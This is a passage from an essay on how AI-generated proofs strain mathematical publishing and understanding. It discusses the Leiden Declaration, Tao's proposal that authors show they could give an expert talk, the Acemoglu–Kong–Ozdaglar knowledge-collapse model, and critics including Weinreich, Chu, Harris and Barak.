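In September 2025, about sixty people from mathematics, computer science, philosophy and other fields met in Leiden to discuss the mechanization of mathematics. The meeting's organizers, Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues (2026), wrote in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI* that AI-generated papers were adding to the load on a publication system "already strained to the breaking point". A smaller group then spent eight months drafting the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which came out on June 2. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

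Several of its 23 recommendations concern the later stages of Tao's chain. Mathematicians who use AI should say so, take full responsibility for the result, and make it easier to review by giving precise references and, where appropriate, a formal proof. Professional organizations should insist that results appear in peer-reviewed outlets, since a press release or blog post can't replace review. They might also require "human descriptions of central arguments" that an AI has found.

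These recommendations move some of the work from referees to authors, which makes sense when referees are scarce. In the backlog example, authors who had to describe their own arguments would submit fewer papers, and each paper would take less time to understand. But the working group doesn't ask universities to hire or promote people for good exposition, so the young mathematician with six months to spare would still have little reason to write it. In *The Leiden Declaration*, Bachman complains that the recommendations do more to preserve the culture of mathematics than its values. Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist who told the University of Edinburgh that the declaration was "wonderful", would probably reject that distinction. He thinks the goal of research is human understanding, and mathematics can therefore thrive only in a community of human mathematicians.

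Under Tao's stricter rule, a result should not be published unless its authors can show that they could give experts a clear, correct and properly attributed talk about it. He would call a proof incomplete if nobody can explain it, even if Lean has accepted it. Tao's rule requires someone to explain the proof, unlike the two-year wait in the Clay Mathematics Institute's rules.

A talk is a good test of understanding because experts can interrupt. Someone who has memorized an AI's summary will get stuck when a colleague asks why the argument needs a certain assumption. A talk also takes much less work than refereeing a long paper in detail, and it limits how much one person can publish, since nobody can prepare fifty expert talks a month.

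Under this rule, Alpöge probably would have failed the test with the Riemann proof, because he couldn't yet produce a readable account of it in November. But outsiders such as Rubinstein could start explaining the proof only because he had released it. The rule therefore makes more sense for journals than for posting a proof online. The authors also may not be the right people to give the talk. Jack Thorne, who lectured on the Riemann proof in Cambridge, had no part in finding it.

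In *On AI and Progress in Mathematics*, Runge (2026) imagines no longer using papers to measure progress. A "Mathematical Universal Machine" would track how far mathematics had advanced, and people would publish mainly to help each other understand it. Proving and explaining would no longer compete, because nobody would earn credit for a paper just by being first. But a machine that measures progress in theorems couldn't judge whose explanations deserved a salary, so somebody would still have to decide that.

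### When private answers replace public ones

A number theorist stuck on a lemma might once have asked about it on a public forum, where the answer could help strangers for years. Today she can ask an AI and get a good answer within a minute, but nobody else sees it. Everyone who does this is better off, yet the public record stops growing.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) built an economic model of this problem in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. People in the model need both general and specific knowledge. A doctor, for example, has to know how diseases work and what is wrong with a particular patient. Specific knowledge is useless without general knowledge. When the doctor works hard on a case, she learns about the patient and also adds a little to what all doctors know. She gains nothing personally from adding to that shared knowledge, so she ignores it when deciding how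 hard to work. In the basic version of the model, AI gives good advice about the patient but adds nothing to general knowledge.

General knowledge grows with effort and goes out of date as the world changes:

$$\frac{1}{X_{\text{next}}} = \frac{1}{X + \lambda I e} + \Sigma^2$$

Here *X* is the stock of general knowledge, measured as the precision of the community's best estimate of a quantity that keeps changing. *e* is each person's effort, and λ is how much a unit of effort adds to public knowledge. *I* is the number of people who pool what they learn, and Σ² is how quickly knowledge goes out of date.

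Suppose Σ² is 1/12, the stock is 4, and everyone's combined effort adds 2. The stock stays at 4 because 1/6 + 1/12 = 1/4. Now suppose AI starts giving good advice and people halve their effort, adding only 1. The stock falls towards 3, where it would settle because 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3.

In the model, effort is less rewarding when there is less general knowledge to combine it with, so people cut their effort again and the stock of knowledge falls further. Whether the stock ever stops falling depends on how sharply people respond to a smaller reward, which economists measure with an elasticity. If the elasticity of effort is 3, a 1% cut in the reward reduces effort by about 3%.

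The critical elasticity is 4. Suppose an already tiny stock of knowledge falls to a hundredth of its size. According to the equation, the effort needed to keep a tiny stock from shrinking is proportional to the square of the stock, so it falls to 1/10,000 of its previous level. The reward for effort is roughly proportional to the square root of a tiny stock, so it falls to a tenth. With an elasticity of 3, effort falls to (1/10)³, or 1/1,000, which is more than enough, so knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 5, effort falls to 1/100,000, which is too little, so the stock shrinks towards zero.

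Acemoglu and his colleagues call this outcome knowledge collapse. When the elasticity is above 4, a society that starts with plenty of general knowledge can keep it as long as the AI's advice isn't too accurate. Above a certain accuracy, the society always ends up with none. When the elasticity is below 4, more accurate AI still reduces general knowledge, but doesn't destroy it. In both cases, long-run welfare is highest at a limited level of accuracy, so regulators might want to make the AI's advice deliberately less precise.

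In the model, improving the way people share knowledge always helps. This fits the argument for explanation, since a good textbook lets many people use what one person has worked out. But the benefit is limited, because when the sharing community is very large, the AI accuracy it can withstand grows only with the logarithm of *I*, the number of people who share. Withstanding each further AI improvement of a given size requires multiplying that number.

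An elasticity above 4 is high. It means that people would cut their effort by more than a third if the reward for it fell by 10%. Nobody has measured the elasticity for mathematicians, and it could be much lower, because many of them would do mathematics without pay. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, criticize popular summaries for leaving out the elasticity condition and presenting collapse as certain. They also point out that people may put the effort they save into harder problems that produce new public knowledge.

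The best evidence for the first step of the mechanism comes from Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer each other's questions. Kallel and El Louadi cite research that found about a quarter fewer questions in the six months after ChatGPT came out, compared with similar sites and with regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted. This shows that public discussion can shrink quickly, but not that programmers know less, since some of the discussion may have moved to places researchers can't see.

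In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that each generation in the model consists of identical people who never overlap with the next. Real communities include older people who pass on what they know. In mathematics, these are the supervisors and textbook writers who do much of what Tao calls canonicalization, and they might preserve general knowledge even if younger people made less effort.

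The basic model also fits mathematics badly because AI now produces general mathematical knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues name formal proof checking as one of the exceptions. When they let AI add to the stock of general knowledge, the stock never falls to zero, but it can still settle at a low level, and more accurate advice still lowers it. But *X* is a quantity of information, so a Lean library that nobody has read could count towards it. If *X* instead means what mathematicians understand in common, AI proofs add nothing to it until somebody learns from them, and the original warning applies again. This is a reinterpretation, and the model's theorems don't show how fast human understanding would decline.

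Michael Harris cites this model in his Boston Review essay, but he is more worried about the culture of mathematics. He describes mathematics as a gift economy, in which a proof, diagram or definition counts only if people share it freely. He thinks companies that sell access to AI have no use for this kind of understanding. Andrew Blumberg, one of First Proof's organizers, told him that mathematicians tend to assume a colleague's proof is in good faith because the colleague has a reputation to lose. A machine has no reputation to lose and can produce wrong proofs endlessly.

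Proof assistants have since made wrong proofs much less of a problem, as long as somebody checks that the formal statement is the intended one. Harris's larger point is that mathematicians understand each other because they share a culture, and that replacing that culture with a commercial substitute would itself be a kind of knowledge collapse. He doesn't say how to tell whether this is happening, but one sign would be that mathematicians explain things to their AI systems more often than to each other.

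### The case for keeping AI out

Weinreich (2026), in *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that even perfect digestion of AI proofs would not preserve human understanding. Weinreich, a specialist in algebraic dynamics, begins with an experiment. Before releasing a finished combinatorics paper, Ronnie Cheng gave the same problem to an AI system called Danus. According to an account Cheng and two colleagues posted in July, Danus solved it with an equivalent proof without having seen the paper.

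Weinreich worries that people will stop writing, because a paper certifies that its author came to understand some mathematics completely, and the author reaches that understanding by writing it. Weinreich asks readers which they understand best: the papers they have refereed, their own rough sketches or the work they have written up. Most mathematicians would surely choose the last. The experiments with students and programmers also suggest that people often learn less when AI does the work for them, though none tested researchers.

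But people can write up a proof that they didn't find. Etingof tells his students to do this with anything an AI proves for them. If understanding comes from writing, mathematicians should write far more exposition, whether or not an AI found the theorem. To justify keeping AI out altogether, Weinreich needs the stronger claim that people must also discover the proof, and there is much less evidence for that.

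Weinreich also doubts that digestion can be a human job for long. Weinreich points out that, by Tao's own disclosure, his account of the Jacobian counterexample reported ideas he had got from an AI while writing it, though the account had seemed to show what people could still contribute. Weinreich compares such a mathematician to a novice who plays two chess grandmasters at once and is certain to win one game or draw both, but only by copying each one's moves against the other.

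You could expose a novice who relays moves between two grandmasters by taking away one of the grandmasters. A talk to experts, like Tao's, would similarly expose a mathematician who was only relaying an argument, because he couldn't answer questions that nobody had answered for him. If Tao can explain the counterexample to experts and use the idea elsewhere, it hardly matters that he learned it from an AI.

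One of Weinreich's proposals would be useful even to people who welcome AI. It would let any mathematician who could show an author's level of understanding of a paper become its co-owner, even after publication. Some papers might have hundreds of co-owners, and journals would decide how people could prove their understanding. Mathematicians would then earn credit, which they already value, for digesting proofs. The proposal would also fix the weakness in Tao's rule, because someone like Thorne could earn credit for mastering a proof that somebody else had released. Weinreich admits that it would take a great deal of time, since explaining one paper fully to a skeptical audience can fill a graduate course.

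Tasmin (identified as Tasmin Chu in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, 2026), the dissenter whose essay appeared on the forum Proofs and Prompts, argues that understanding depends on a social setting, and that AI damages this setting even if people keep digesting its proofs.

AI can also discourage mathematicians from sharing early ideas. A mathematician who describes a half-finished idea in a seminar now risks having someone in the audience finish it with AI that evening. She may instead keep the idea to herself until she has a hundred-page paper, and her colleagues then miss the early conversations from which they would have learned the most. The community would digest less new mathematics as a result, even if nobody changed how they read papers.

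Chu also compares mathematics to a living language, which people listen to so that they can eventually speak it. If AI did all the speaking, mathematics would become like Latin, which people study without needing to say anything new in it, and she observes that people don't learn dead languages very well. She expects many to lose interest in mathematics if their own work adds nothing. She reports that other doctoral students her age say they will leave if conditions get worse.

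That could matter more than any change in how fast AI works. In the backlog example, if half the people who digest proofs left, the field would absorb 10 proofs a month instead of 20, however many arrived. Something similar happened in the study of foliations when Thurston proved theorems so quickly that others saw no credit left to win. Chu's evidence about students comes only from conversations, though, and she doesn't say how many students she spoke to.

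She thinks the best objection to banning AI is that a ban would itself reduce human understanding, since people can learn so much from what AI finds. She concedes that mathematics would advance more slowly without AI, and relies instead on her moral case against AI companies. She also concedes that a ban is unlikely to work, because people could use AI secretly. She supports rewarding teaching, textbooks and communication, and would consider limiting how many papers each person may publish in a year. Her remaining objection to making digestion mathematicians' main job is that they would lose most of the original work they enjoy.

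### Training people and paying them

Tao agrees with the dissenters about students and wants tight limits on AI in their training, because handing in correct homework isn't enough to make someone a mathematician. Students would still learn to speak the language, in Chu's terms, even if machines later produced most new theorems. Go professionals similarly train with programs but regularly play without them.

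Commelin and colleagues also suggest changing what students learn, with more practice in posing problems, communicating ideas and criticizing arguments. Digestion requires these skills, but practicing them can't simply replace proving things, because a student who has never struggled with a proof will find it hard to see where someone else's goes wrong. Universities also have to enforce limits on AI use, which is hard outside the exam room, as the Brown course that supposedly banned AI suggests.

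Strict limits on AI during training don't settle what graduates will do afterwards. Students might be less willing to spend five years proving theorems by hand if they expect a career of explaining a machine's proofs rather than writing their own.

Barak argues on Windows on Theory that Hardy's scorn for explainers is not a permanent feature of mathematics, because mathematicians have changed what they reward before. In the sixteenth century, Italian mathematicians won jobs in public equation-solving duels, so they kept their best formulas secret. Proving theorems became the most prized activity only later. Euclid and al-Khwarizmi, the Persian scholar whose work gave algebra its name, are famous less for new discoveries than for organizing what people already knew.

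Barak also says that mathematicians themselves could change the rewards. Universities pay their salaries but mostly leave it to other mathematicians to judge whose work is good. If mathematicians decided that a superb account of an AI proof deserved a permanent job, many universities would probably go along. Mathematicians could start with the next hiring committee, without a ban on AI or an agreement with any company.

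He gives two reasons for society to keep paying for this. People need education to stay in control of their future as AI becomes more powerful, and nobody can predict which ideas will turn out to be useful. Hardy wrote in 1940 that nobody had found a warlike use for number theory or relativity, but cryptography now uses number theory and satellite navigation uses relativity. The second reason supports curiosity-driven research more than human researchers, because an AI could also pursue questions with no obvious use. Barak replies that replacing people now would be reckless, because it would take a long time to find out whether AI did this as well as they do.

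Chu objects on moral grounds to helping companies she considers dangerous, and her objection would stand even if AI made every mathematician wiser. Neither Tao nor Barak answers it. They also don't show that enough talented people would choose a career spent mostly on digesting results from other people or machines. Barak points out that chess is thriving, but chess players still get to compete with each other.

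Nobody has measured how fast mathematicians digest AI proofs, either, so the 20 a month in the backlog example is a guess. A mathematical society could start with the 377 results that OpenAI released together in October. A year after the release, it could pick fifty of them at random and count how many have at least one person who can give the kind of talk Tao describes. Repeating this every year with new results would show whether mathematicians were keeping up, and publishing the names of the people who could give the talks would give them some of the credit they now lack.
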